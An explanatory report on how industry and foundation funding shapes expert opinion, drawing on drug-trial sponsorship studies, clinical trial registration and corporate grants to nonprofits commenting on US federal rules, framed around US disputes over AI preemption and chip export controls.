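# Industry funding and expert opinion on AI competition and AI safety

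## How money reaches experts and how its effect can be measured

Governments usually take outside advice when they write rules for an industry. Academics, engineers, lawyers and former officials testify before legislatures, comment on draft regulations and publish reports. Companies, foundations and governments pay for much of that work. Many of the experts belong to think tanks, nonprofit organisations that produce policy research and advice and usually depend on donors. When a donor stands to gain or lose from the advice, the expert has a conflict of interest, which is a financial, career or other stake that could bias their judgement, whether or not it does.

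Researchers who study this money usually begin by looking for a funding effect, a difference in conclusions between funded and unfunded work that favors the funder's interest. Such differences are common. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) cites reviews of the evidence on sugar and obesity, in which authors with soda-industry funding were much more likely to report no clear link. The cause is harder to establish, because a company may end up with friendly research either by paying people who already agreed with it or by changing what people wrote. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, since a rule that protects researchers from pressure does nothing about a company that funds people who already agree with it.

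In the United States, the question bears on several AI disputes, including whether states or the federal government should write the rules. States have passed their own AI laws, and the Trump administration wants federal preemption, a national law that overrides them. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) lists the administration's main attempts: a December 2025 executive order telling the attorney general to form a task force against state AI laws, a legislative framework in March 2026 and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement in July. None is a statute. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House draft that would have overridden state laws for that period. This dispute overlaps with the one over safety rules for the most capable models. AI companies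 have made voluntary commitments, while advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders in September asking for binding federal standards that leave states free to go further. By December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) had counted three proposals in Congress that would let a new regulator block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws, and they welcomed all three in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Their outlet, Transformer, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds AI safety groups.

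The other dispute is over export controls, which are government limits on selling certain goods abroad. Since 2022 American companies have needed licences to sell certain advanced computing chips to China. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) describes how the policy then loosened. In December 2025 President Trump said the chipmaker Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States, and a rule the next month opened such sales to case-by-case review. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that restrictions give the Chinese company Huawei a protected home market in which to grow. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted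 China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports both positions. Both men have a stake in the outcome, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use them.

### The routes money takes

A general grant supports an organisation and lets its staff decide what to work on. A project grant pays for one study or programme. Under a research contract, the funder often sets the research question and may also restrict what the think tank can publish. On Think Tanks' *Undue influence* (2014), which describes how foreign governments pay for policy research in developing countries, presents general grants as leaving a think tank the most control. It still expresses scepticism about them, because the same donors run large research programmes with fixed agendas, and a director who hopes for the next grant can work out which policies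 those donors like.

Money also goes to individuals. A company can hire a professor as a consultant, and a foundation can pay an analyst's salary for a year or two through a fellowship. Sponsors who pay for travel to an event also have a say in who speaks there. On Think Tanks asks whether a fully paid invitation will go to a researcher who is enthusiastic about a donor's favourite welfare scheme or to a colleague who has reservations about it.

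Some support involves no cash. Researchers who study a social media platform need its data, and academics who want to run large AI experiments may need a company's computers. The company can attach conditions to either. When Meta, which owns Facebook, worked with academics on a study of the 2020 US election, it picked two lead academics who already had ties to the company, and every experimental design needed its approval. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount that the project's outside observer called the arrangement "independence by permission".

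Companies and foundations also pay advocacy groups, which lobby, comment on draft rules and sign open letters. In the United States, much of this money counts as charity. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 6.3% of giving by the foundations of large American companies may be politically motivated. That giving amounts to two and a half times what political action committees (PACs), which collect money for candidates, contribute in a year.

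Election spending is a separate channel, often used by the same donors. Campaign advertising can affect which legislators are in office to read experts' research, though it doesn't change the research itself. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend without limit to elect or defeat federal candidates, provided it gives nothing to the candidates themselves. It must name its donors, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* points out that the original source of the money can stay hidden, for instance when the named donor is itself a nonprofit. Dark money is political spending by groups that need not name their donors to the public. USAFacts' *Dark money definition* includes social welfare organisations, labour unions and trade associations among these groups, which report what they bought but not who paid. Petry (2026), in *Dark Money Strategies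 Evolve to Keep Funders Hidden*, put dark money spending on federal races in 2024 at $1.9 billion or more, nearly double the previous record. According to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) by the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter disclosure, OpenAI, Anthropic and a few executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections.

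### Selection and influence

Selection occurs when a funder backs people who already agree with it, so their view is heard more even though nobody changes their mind. Influence occurs when money changes what an expert says, omits or concludes. A funder can achieve either without dictating conclusions, most simply by choosing whom to pay.

A funder can also choose which question gets studied. Coca-Cola has paid for extensive research on the link between sedentary habits and obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos, which does cause lung cancer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial distraction", because sound research on one cause draws attention away from another. Framing applies the same choice to a whole policy debate, by selecting the question, comparison or danger it focuses on.

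Self-censorship takes even less effort from the funder. A researcher who needs a company's data for their next paper may decide not to publish something the company would dislike, and outsiders will never see the unpublished work. In amplification, the funder promotes research that already exists, paying for copies, publicity, travel and a seat on the panel without trying to influence the author.

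Selection and amplification can skew the published literature even when no scholar changes their mind. Suppose ten scholars study a proposed rule. Five favour it, five oppose it, and each publishes two papers a year, so 10 of the year's 20 papers support the rule. A donor who likes the rule then gives grants to the five supporters, who hire assistants and triple their output to six papers each. The supporters now publish 30 papers a year and the opponents still publish 10, so 75% of the papers support the rule. A legislative aide who counts papers will report that the field backs the rule three to one, while a poll of the ten scholars would still be evenly split.

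If a fraction *s* of scholars already agrees with the donor, and the donor multiplies those scholars' output by *m*, their share of publications becomes *ms* / (*ms* + 1 − *s*). With two supporters in ten, tripling their output raises the share from 20% to about 43%, and quadrupling it raises the share to half. With no supporters, the share stays at zero whatever the donor spends. Selection therefore depends on real disagreement among experts, and it has the largest effect where the field is already split.

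Something close to this happened in cardiology. Holman and Bruner's *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) describes a disagreement that began in the late 1970s about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. A cautious group around Bernard Lown at Harvard tested the drugs by counting deaths, which takes years and is expensive. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether a drug made the heartbeat more regular, which takes days or weeks. Drug companies paid for the quick studies and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference they convened on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs. The methods he published in 1986 were the ones he had advocated in 1978, before the industry money, so the companies had not bought his opinion. But the quick measure became the default even among researchers without company funding, and doctors prescribed the drugs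 widely until a large randomised trial reported in 1989 that they sharply raised the risk of death. The drugs are estimated to have killed tens of thousands of people, if not hundreds of thousands.

After Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. For Winkle, this was selection, because he lost the money but kept his view. However, the cancellation gave any colleague who heard about it a new reason to be careful, and this is how selection starts to produce influence.

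Holman and Bruner used a computer simulation to answer the objection that the funded cardiologists must have been swayed without noticing. Their simulated researchers revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and funding has no effect on how they do so. Twenty researchers choose between two treatments, one that succeeds 50% of the time and one that succeeds 45%. Each uses a slightly different method, and some methods happen to favour the worse treatment. Industry funds only those whose methods make the worse treatment look clearly better, and the money lets them run more trials. When a researcher retires, the replacement copies the method of an existing researcher, with a probability equal to that researcher's share of all the trials. If the same rule applied to the ten scholars, a newcomer would have a 75% chance of training with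 the donor's side, so the imbalance would outlast the grants.

Even modest company funding made the simulated community significantly less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more funding reduced the likelihood further. An independent public funder did not help if it rewarded the most productive researchers, because company-paid trials counted towards their productivity. The model is far simpler than any real field, and its numbers are not estimates of real-world effects. It does show that a biased consensus can form even when researchers are honest and funding is based on merit.

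### Telling the two apart

An outsider who has only the 40 papers in the example and a list of grants would see that all 30 funded papers support the rule and all 10 unfunded papers oppose it. Selection would produce this record, but so would influence, if all ten scholars first opposed the rule and the five the donor paid then changed sides. Funding correlates perfectly with conclusions in both cases. But under selection the money raised the share of papers supporting the rule from 50% to 75%, while under influence it raised that share from zero to 75% and reversed the opinion of half the field. Further analysis of the same 40 papers cannot show which of these happened.

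Comparing what experts wrote before and after a grant can show whether the donor selected people who already agreed with it or whether their views changed. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) describes a change of view at a professional body for children's dentists that received $1 million from the Coca-Cola Foundation. The body had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began to describe the evidence as "unclear". New research or new leadership could also explain that shift, so measuring the gift's effect requires comparing the body with similar organisations that received nothing over the same years.

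When there are many grants, their timing gives better evidence of whether money changes opinion. If recipients move towards a donor's position soon after each payment, a general sympathy between the two is a poor explanation, because the sympathy was there in other years as well. Bertrand and colleagues applied this test to nonprofits' comments on US federal rules, comparing each company and recipient with the same pair at other times. They concede that a company might give to a nonprofit only when the two happen to agree on an upcoming rule, in which case the agreement leads to the grant. They reasonably doubt that companies can time their grants so precisely, but timing alone cannot rule this out.

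Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists assess for American courts how likely a sex offender is to reoffend, and experts on opposing sides have tended to score the same offender in favour of whichever side hired them. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) sets out two explanations: lawyers pick experts whose attitudes already suit them, or experts drift towards the side that pays. An experiment can separate the two, because chance decides who works for whom. For theirs, Murrie and Boccaccini offered experienced practitioners a free two-day workshop in return for paid consulting work for a state agency. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* covers 108 of these practitioners. Each met a lawyer and scored the same four case files, and a random draw determined whether they believed they were working for the prosecution or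 the defence.

Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. Because the experts were assigned to sides at random, prior attitudes cannot account for the gap. Either the payment or the sense of being on a side caused it, and the study's design does not separate the two. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* adds that some of the experts showed no bias. The National Science Foundation, a US government agency with no obvious interest in the scores, funded the study.

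The size of the effect may not carry over to policy research, because courtrooms are more partisan than universities or think tanks, and a few days of consulting differ from a grant that a researcher hopes to renew for a decade. The experts in the follow-up surveys knew that this kind of allegiance existed in their profession but often did not think it applied to them, and that finding probably does carry over. A researcher's sincere assurance that a grant made no difference is therefore weak evidence.

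## Drug company sponsorship and the registration of clinical trials

Drug companies pay for most of the trials that test their products. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites estimates that industry funds 70% of clinical trials and that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. Researchers have measured how funding affects results more often in medicine than in any other field. Trials within one area of medicine tend to be alike, and most published reports declare who paid, so analysts can sort them by funder and compare the results. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* counts hundreds of such comparisons since the mid-1990s.

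*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials. The review was produced for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, and the 2017 edition was still on Cochrane's site in August 2026. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on what trial protocols should contain, relies on its figures.

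The review measures the gap with a risk ratio, the share of sponsored studies with a favourable finding divided by the share among other studies. For results on whether the product worked, the ratio was 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. For the studies' overall conclusions, the ratio was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51), which would make it 67 of every 100. Only four papers compared findings on harms, and they were too imprecise to show a difference. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

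They also examined whether standard quality checks could explain the gap. These checks cover matters such as whether patients were assigned to the drug at random, whether patients and doctors knew who was getting it, and how many patients dropped out. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on nearly all of these checks, and did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting the drug. Grading each study with the usual checklist would therefore not reveal the source of the gap.

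Lundh and colleagues write that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable findings, but their comparison cannot establish this. The sponsored and unsponsored studies often tested different products, and companies may pay for trials of the drugs they think most likely to work. A fairer comparison keeps the treatment the same and varies the funder. In *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues assembled 554 meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of trials on one question, to compare commercial and non-commercial trials within each. A preliminary analysis of about a fifth of them gave a ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). This means that if non-commercial trials found that a treatment cut the odds of a heart attack by 20%, commercial trials of similar treatments would typically find a 28% cut.

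Some specialties show no gap between industry-funded trials and others. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found practically identical effects in cardiovascular trials with and without industry money, but only 12% of its trials had no industry money, so it could easily have missed a difference. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* found no link between conflicts of interest and results favoring the funder in 178 hand surgery trials. The size of the funding effect evidently varies across medicine, so an average from drug trials is a poor guide to any particular field.

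Oostrom made the tightest comparison, using 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics in which different funders paid to test the same pairs of drugs. The drug company Wyeth, for example, made the antidepressant Effexor and paid for trials against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three with other funding.

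For each pair, Oostrom measured how much better a drug did than its comparator when its maker had a financial tie to the trial, then subtracted the margin when the maker had none. In trials with ties to the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine, 47% of patients on the drug responded, against 31% on a placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In trials without those ties, the response rates were 25% and 23%, a gap of 2 points. The funding effect for paroxetine against placebo is therefore 14 points.

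Across all the pairs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker had a stake. The effect was larger, at 83%, where industry funded every trial of a pair and only the company changed, presumably because each rival sponsor's trials favor its own drug. The effect shrank when Oostrom gave more weight to trials with more patients, and for antipsychotics alone it was too small to distinguish from zero. US government grants supported the work. Oostrom also confirmed the suspicion about the simpler comparisons, finding that companies test more effective drugs and choose weaker rivals to test them against.

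### How a sponsored trial comes to favour the sponsor

A company's choice of comparator, the treatment its drug is tested against, can determine much of a trial's result before any patient enrols. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another product of the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be faultless and still not show doctors whether a competitor's older drug works better.

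The choice of dose can also favour a sponsor's drug. Too little of a rival drug makes it look weak, and too much gives it extra side effects. The choice of patients matters as well, as a dispute over the herbal remedy St John's wort showed. An unsponsored review in 1996 found that the herb beat a placebo in mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then ran a trial that found the herb ineffective in major depression. The trial's investigators criticised the earlier research for using inadequate doses of the antidepressants it compared with the herb. Critics of Pfizer's trial answered that its patients were seriously depressed and that nobody had expected the herb to help them.

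In Oostrom's data, differences in dose, trial length and patients accounted for only about 4% of the funding effect, though the share could be as high as 45% within the margin of error. The estimate excludes the choice of comparator, which Oostrom held fixed.

The sponsor also chooses what to measure. *Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome* attributes part of industry's better record to surrogate endpoints, which are laboratory values or scans that stand in for illness or death. Morganroth and Winkle measured one of these, a regular heartbeat, and patients died while it improved. Once the data are in, a sponsor that measured a dozen outcomes can lead with the one that went well.

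Many unfavourable trials are never published. Researchers can detect this for new drugs because a company seeking approval must give the FDA the results of all its main trials. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* (Ioannidis, 2008) summarises a comparison of the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the medical journals. The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and the companies published all but one of those. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 11% of the non-positive trials were published in a form that matched the FDA's verdict. The drugs' average advantage over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files.

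Oostrom's rough calculations also suggest that missing trials are the main cause of the funding effect. Omitting trials can produce such an effect even when every published trial is honest. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in Oostrom's data, which suggests that about four trials took place for each one in the data. If the missing trials resembled the unpublished ones that Oostrom could find, including them would remove about half of the funding effect under a cautious version of this assumption and 90% under a bolder one.

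Finally, authors can describe their results more favorably than the data justify. Lundh and colleagues found that results and conclusions agreed less often in sponsored studies than in others, with a ratio of 0.83, although only six papers addressed the question. Turner and colleagues give the example of desvenlafaxine, an antidepressant approved in 2008. Two trials failed to show a clear benefit on their planned analysis. The only published article pooled them, used a different method to handle dropouts and opened with a statistically significant result. It reported the separate failures on the fifth page of the results section and did not mention them in the abstract.

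### Registration before and after 2000

Registration is meant to stop researchers from hiding trials or choosing the outcome late. Before any results exist, they enter the trial in a public database and state its primary outcome, the measure that will decide whether the treatment worked. Under the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly beneficial on any one measure. If a trial takes 20 unrelated measures, the chance that at least one shows a significant benefit is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Real measures overlap, so the true figure is lower, but a false positive is still far more likely when the outcome is picked afterwards than when it is named in advance.

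A 1997 US law created the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only registered trials, a rule that applied to trials starting from July 2005. A 2007 law also required many sponsors to post their results.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because investigators publish nearly all of them, so unpublished failures could not distort the comparison much. The sample covers trials from 1970 to 2012 that tested a drug or dietary supplement against cardiovascular disease and had direct costs above $500,000 a year.

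| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Placebo as the comparator | 18 (60%) | 16 (64%) |

The drop from 57% to 8% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The one early trial that found harm was the trial of heart-rhythm drugs that ended the practice Holman and Bruner describe. Kaplan and Irvin's best evidence that registration caused the drop is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. If the investigators had been free to present those measures as their main results, nearly half of the later trials might have looked successful, which is not far from the earlier rate.

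Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the drop. Tougher comparators cannot account for it, since the use of placebos barely changed. A retreat by industry cannot either, because companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials. A shortage of good new drugs is an unlikely cause, since the FDA had already approved all of the treatments. They were less able to rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for any added treatment to achieve. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

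The design cannot separate these causes. No early trial was registered before publication and every later one was, so anything else that changed around 2000 would produce the same pattern, and Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show causation. By the start dates they list, 18 of the 25 later trials had funding before 2000, the year the registry opened, so many were probably registered when already under way. Registration could still have stopped their investigators from switching outcomes at the end, but it did not fix the outcome before the work began.

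Large trials in general also tend not to find a significant benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials (27.5%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome, well above 8% but well below 57%. The institute whose trials were studied ran one of the two searches for them, and it had some interest in a finding that reflects well on its rigour. The criteria are explicit, though, and the paper lists every trial, so others can check the count.

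Kaplan and Irvin studied a public funder's trials, so their result does not show how registration changes the funding effect, but Oostrom's does. In trials published up to 2005, a drug's measured effect was about 0.22 standard deviations larger when its maker sponsored the trial. In later trials the gain was about 0.07. It was close to zero in registered trials, although only 12% of the sample had ever registered and the difference from unregistered trials was statistically weak. Turner and colleagues found a similar change in antidepressants approved from 2008 to 2013. Of the 15 trials that were not positive, 7 (47%) were published in a form that matched the FDA's verdict, up from 11% for older drugs. Journal rules, the 2007 law, lawsuits and bad publicity all arrived within a few years of one another, so none of these studies can show that registration alone caused the change. But they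 agree on its direction, and the reporting of failures improved, as the theory predicts.

### Missing results and switched outcomes

Registration works only if someone checks the registry. In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders about some 3,000 trials to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Some of these trials were publicly funded, so companies are not the only ones who fail to report. In an analysis released with the reminders, 29.6% of the studies very probably required by law to post results had posted none (FDA, 2026). The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, but RAPS, the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, found no sign on the FDA's website that the agency had levied any in five years. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received formal letters in October.

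Companies have a better record when the FDA has asked for a particular study. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* covers a July 2026 paper which found that companies had completed the required follow-up work for nearly nine in ten drugs and had published most of the results. Meanwhile, new drugs are being approved on less evidence. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed every new drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 approvals were most often supported by a single study. The share of studies with industry sponsors rose over the period, and sponsors took longer on average to post results than the one year the law allows. When a drug has only one supporting study, it is harder to detect whether the company chose a comparator or outcome that suited it.

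Researchers also sometimes register one outcome and publish another. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review from November 2026, cites a survey of 27 studies in which the median share of trials with a mismatch in the primary outcome was 31%. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* reports a major mismatch in 76 of 285 registered trials published in journals on digestive and liver disease. The most common mismatch, in 32 trials, was a change in when researchers measured the outcome. In 21 trials the article omitted the registered outcome, and in 13 a secondary outcome replaced it. Highly ranked journals did no better than the rest. Some changes have innocent reasons, such as a follow-up period that proved impractical, and a mismatch alone does not show that researchers were seeking a better result. Registration lets outsiders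 see the change and ask about it.

Turner and colleagues favour a stricter version called Registered Reports. A journal reviews the question and method and decides whether to publish before the study begins, so the result cannot influence the author's or editor's decision. More than 300 journals offered this by late 2021, but few major medical journals did.

### Applying the remedy to policy research

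A think tank's report on an AI bill seldom has a primary outcome. Its author may consider compliance costs, public safety and the position of American companies against Chinese ones, then decide what to stress after seeing the evidence. This is normal, but readers cannot tell which figures the author left out or whether a different funder would have led to a different emphasis.

Authors could still register part of this work. Estimates of what a state AI law would cost companies and forecasts of how many advanced chips China will make are both numerical, so an author could publish the method in advance and specify which number will count as the main result. Economists already have similar registries. Oostrom notes that these have arguably achieved less than the medical ones, because registration is not compulsory and economic studies share fewer standard outcomes. Both problems would be worse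 for think tanks, which publish their own reports and so have no editor to reject unregistered ones.

Legal analysis and strategic argument offer nothing to register. A funder could instead promise, before the work starts, to let the author publish it whatever its conclusions, and independent research bodies write such promises into their rules. This would deal with shelved reports, which may be the larger problem if policy research resembles drug trials. Nobody can currently tell whether it does. Researchers found the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA held a complete set, but no agency has a list of the policy reports that companies and foundations have paid for but not published.

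The Cochrane result on quality checks applies more directly to policy studies. The author of a policy study chooses what to compare the proposal with. A federal AI law looks cheap compared with fifty conflicting state laws and expensive compared with no regulation, and an analyst can do either calculation without error. Checking the arithmetic will not reveal how much the choice of comparison mattered, though a reader who knows who paid for the report may discount it. Registration would not prevent a lopsided comparison either, since an author can register one in good faith and carry it out exactly as planned.

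Oostrom's design suggests a better check, which is to compare answers to the same question from people with different funders. Two cost estimates for one bill would work if they counted the same costs. Think tank reports are rarely comparable in this way because each think tank picks its own question. Public comments on draft federal rules are more comparable because companies, charities and advocacy groups all respond to the same text within the same few weeks.

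## Corporate grants and nonprofit comments on US federal rules

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US federal agency that wants to change a regulation must publish a draft, let anyone comment on it, and consider the comments before finishing the rule. The comment period usually lasts 30 to 60 days. The agency then publishes the final text with a discussion of the arguments it received. Most agencies post the comments on regulations.gov, so researchers can compare what a bank, a church and an environmental group wrote about the same draft.

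Officials have reason to weigh comments from companies and nonprofits differently. An electric utility knows what an efficiency standard will cost, but it gains by exaggerating. A nonprofit appears to gain nothing, so its agreement makes the utility's claim easier to believe. *Hall of Mirrors*, by Bertrand and colleagues, examines what happens when the company has been giving the nonprofit money. Two Canadian research funders with no evident stake in the result, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, supported two of the five researchers.

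### Matching grants to comments

The team began with 1,397 companies that appeared in the Fortune 500 or the S&P 500 between 1995 and 2016, and found charitable foundations for 532 of them. Foundations must list every grant above $5,000 on their yearly tax returns, but the returns identify recipients by name, city and state, without a tax number, so the team matched the names to a master list of nonprofits. They then collected about 980,000 comments that organisations had filed from 2003 to 2016 and matched the commenters' names too. The final data included 892 companies that had commented at least once, and about 11,000 nonprofits that had both commented and received a grant from one of the foundations.

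On average, about a tenth of a company's comments were on rules that a nonprofit it had recently funded also commented on. Almost half of all company comments were on rules the government classes as significant, often because they affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. Only about a tenth of rules are in this class. For every five comments from companies on significant rules, agencies received three from nonprofits with a financial tie to a company that commented on the same rule.

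The tax returns cover only part of the money, because gifts that a company or its executives make directly, rather than through a foundation, leave no comparable public record. In *The Political Power of Firms* (2025), team members Bombardini and Trebbi count charitable giving, along with dark money, among the more opaque channels of corporate influence.

### What changes after a grant

Companies tend to support nonprofits in their own field. The drug company Bayer is more likely to fund health charities, and both Bayer and those charities are more likely to comment on health rules, so funded nonprofits would often comment on the same rules as their donors even if the grants had no effect. To account for this, Bertrand and colleagues compared each company and nonprofit with the same pair at other times. A grant counts as recent if the company made it in the year of the comment or the year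 before. The confidence intervals below were calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Comparison | Difference with a recent grant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company and nonprofit comment on the same rule | The same pair in other years | 76% more often | 33% to 119% |
| Similarity of their two comments | The same pair on other rules | 0.061 standard deviations | −0.008 to 0.130 |
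| Similarity of the company's comment to the agency's discussion | Other companies commenting on the same rule | 0.156 standard deviations | 0.056 to 0.256 |

The 76% increase is small in absolute terms. Across 122 million combinations of company, nonprofit and year, the two commented on the same rule in 0.175% of cases, and a recent grant added 0.133 percentage points to that rate. When the team also accounted for how active each company and each nonprofit was in each year, the increase fell to 46%.

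The 76% is relative to the rate for all possible pairs of companies and nonprofits, most of which are unrelated. Companies and their recent grantees commented on the same rule much more often, in roughly 1.3% of cases, and the 0.133 percentage points are about a tenth of that rate. Most of the rest reflects lasting features of the pair, such as a shared field. It may also include the effect of steady funding, because when a company gives to the same nonprofit every year, there is no year without a grant for comparison.

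The timing of the increase suggests that the grant matters. In the strictest version of the test, grants made in the year after a comment were not linked to joint commenting, which counts against the idea that companies reward nonprofits after they comment. The team also followed pairs for five years before and after a first grant, leaving out those with a second grant within five years, and found that joint commenting rose sharply after the grant.

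The team compared wording with software that turns each comment into a list of numbers based on the words it uses, giving more weight to words that are rare in other comments. Two comments count as similar when their lists have similar proportions. After a grant, similarity rose by only 0.061 standard deviations, and the confidence interval includes zero. If similarity followed a bell curve, an increase of that size would move a typical pair from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. A looser comparison, which adjusts for each company's and each nonprofit's average similarity but does not compare each pair with itself over time, gave a more precise estimate of 0.047.

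Two comments can use similar words and still disagree. Bertrand and colleagues checked for this by counting the negative words in each comment, and found that companies and their recent grantees were neither closer nor further apart in tone than other pairs. The evidence that a grant brings positions together is therefore limited to similar vocabulary.

In one of their examples, comparing a bank's comment with a nonprofit's cannot settle who persuaded whom. Bank of America gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, which works to improve access to housing and credit for minorities and low-income families. The next year both commented on a rule that would make lenders keep 5% of the risk on mortgages they sold to investors, with an exemption for the safest loans. Both objected that demanding large down payments would shut out borrowers. Greenlining's chief executive, Debra Gore-Mann,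 responded in *Lobbying’s Secret Frontier* in Chicago Booth Review, which is published by the business school where Bertrand teaches. Gore-Mann said that funding had never influenced the institute's advocacy, and that the institute took similar comments from banks as a sign that it had persuaded them.

Finally, the team looked for an effect in the agency's discussion of a final rule. One rule they describe limited banks' trading for their own profit. Wells Fargo complained that a draft would force banks to analyse their trades one transaction at a time. In their discussion, the regulators addressed this complaint and explained that they had replaced the phrase "purchase or sale" with "underwriting position". The Black Economic Council, which had recently received a Wells Fargo grant, had also objected that the rule was too complex.

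On average, an agency's discussion of a rule was closer to a company's comment when one of the company's recent grantees had also commented. The difference fell from 0.156 to 0.110 standard deviations after the team adjusted for each organisation's usual writing style. Agencies that regularly name commenters also mentioned these companies 33% more often. Across all agencies, many of which rarely name commenters, the differences in citations were much smaller, and some were not statistically significant.

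This result is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the one on joint commenting. A company that cares a lot about a rule may fund allies, meet officials and write a better comment all at once. Controlling for lobbying spending did not change the estimates, but lobbying reports list only the agencies a company contacted, so the team could not match the spending to particular rules. An agency may also repeat an argument at length to reject it. The result therefore supports the team's more cautious claim, that the company gets more attention, better than the claim that it gets the rule it wants.

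### Comments for sale or comments made affordable

Bertrand and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is influence, where a nonprofit changes what it tells the agency in return for money, which they call "comments for sale." The other is selection, where the company finds a nonprofit that already agrees with it and pays for the staff time needed to write a comment.

The rise in joint commenting fits both explanations, since a nonprofit will comment more often whether the grant influenced its opinion or only paid for its time. The wording of the comments should help distinguish them. If a grant only pays for time, the nonprofit's wording should be no closer to the company's than at other times, unless the company gives only when the two happen to agree. The wording did move closer, which favours influence, but the shift is small and its interval includes zero. When the team compared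 companies and nonprofits of the same kind commenting to the same agency, which holds the topic roughly constant, the shift was 0.032 standard deviations and equally uncertain.

Extra staff time could also bring a nonprofit's wording closer to a company's without changing anybody's opinion. Companies' comments tend to be technical, and a nonprofit that can afford an analyst may write more technical comments too. Removing each organisation's usual style did not weaken the result, but it would not remove an improvement that came with the grant. The timing is therefore fairly strong evidence that grants affect which nonprofits comment, but weak evidence about whether they affect what the nonprofits think.

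Documents from individual cases give more direct evidence of influence. The Coca-Cola Company gave $1.5 million to the Global Energy Balance Network, a group that blamed obesity mainly on lack of exercise. Emails obtained by the Associated Press showed that the company's chief health and science officer had edited the group's mission statement and advised on its leaders. Save the Children, which had campaigned for soda taxes in several states, stopped doing so in 2010 after receiving more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo in 2009.

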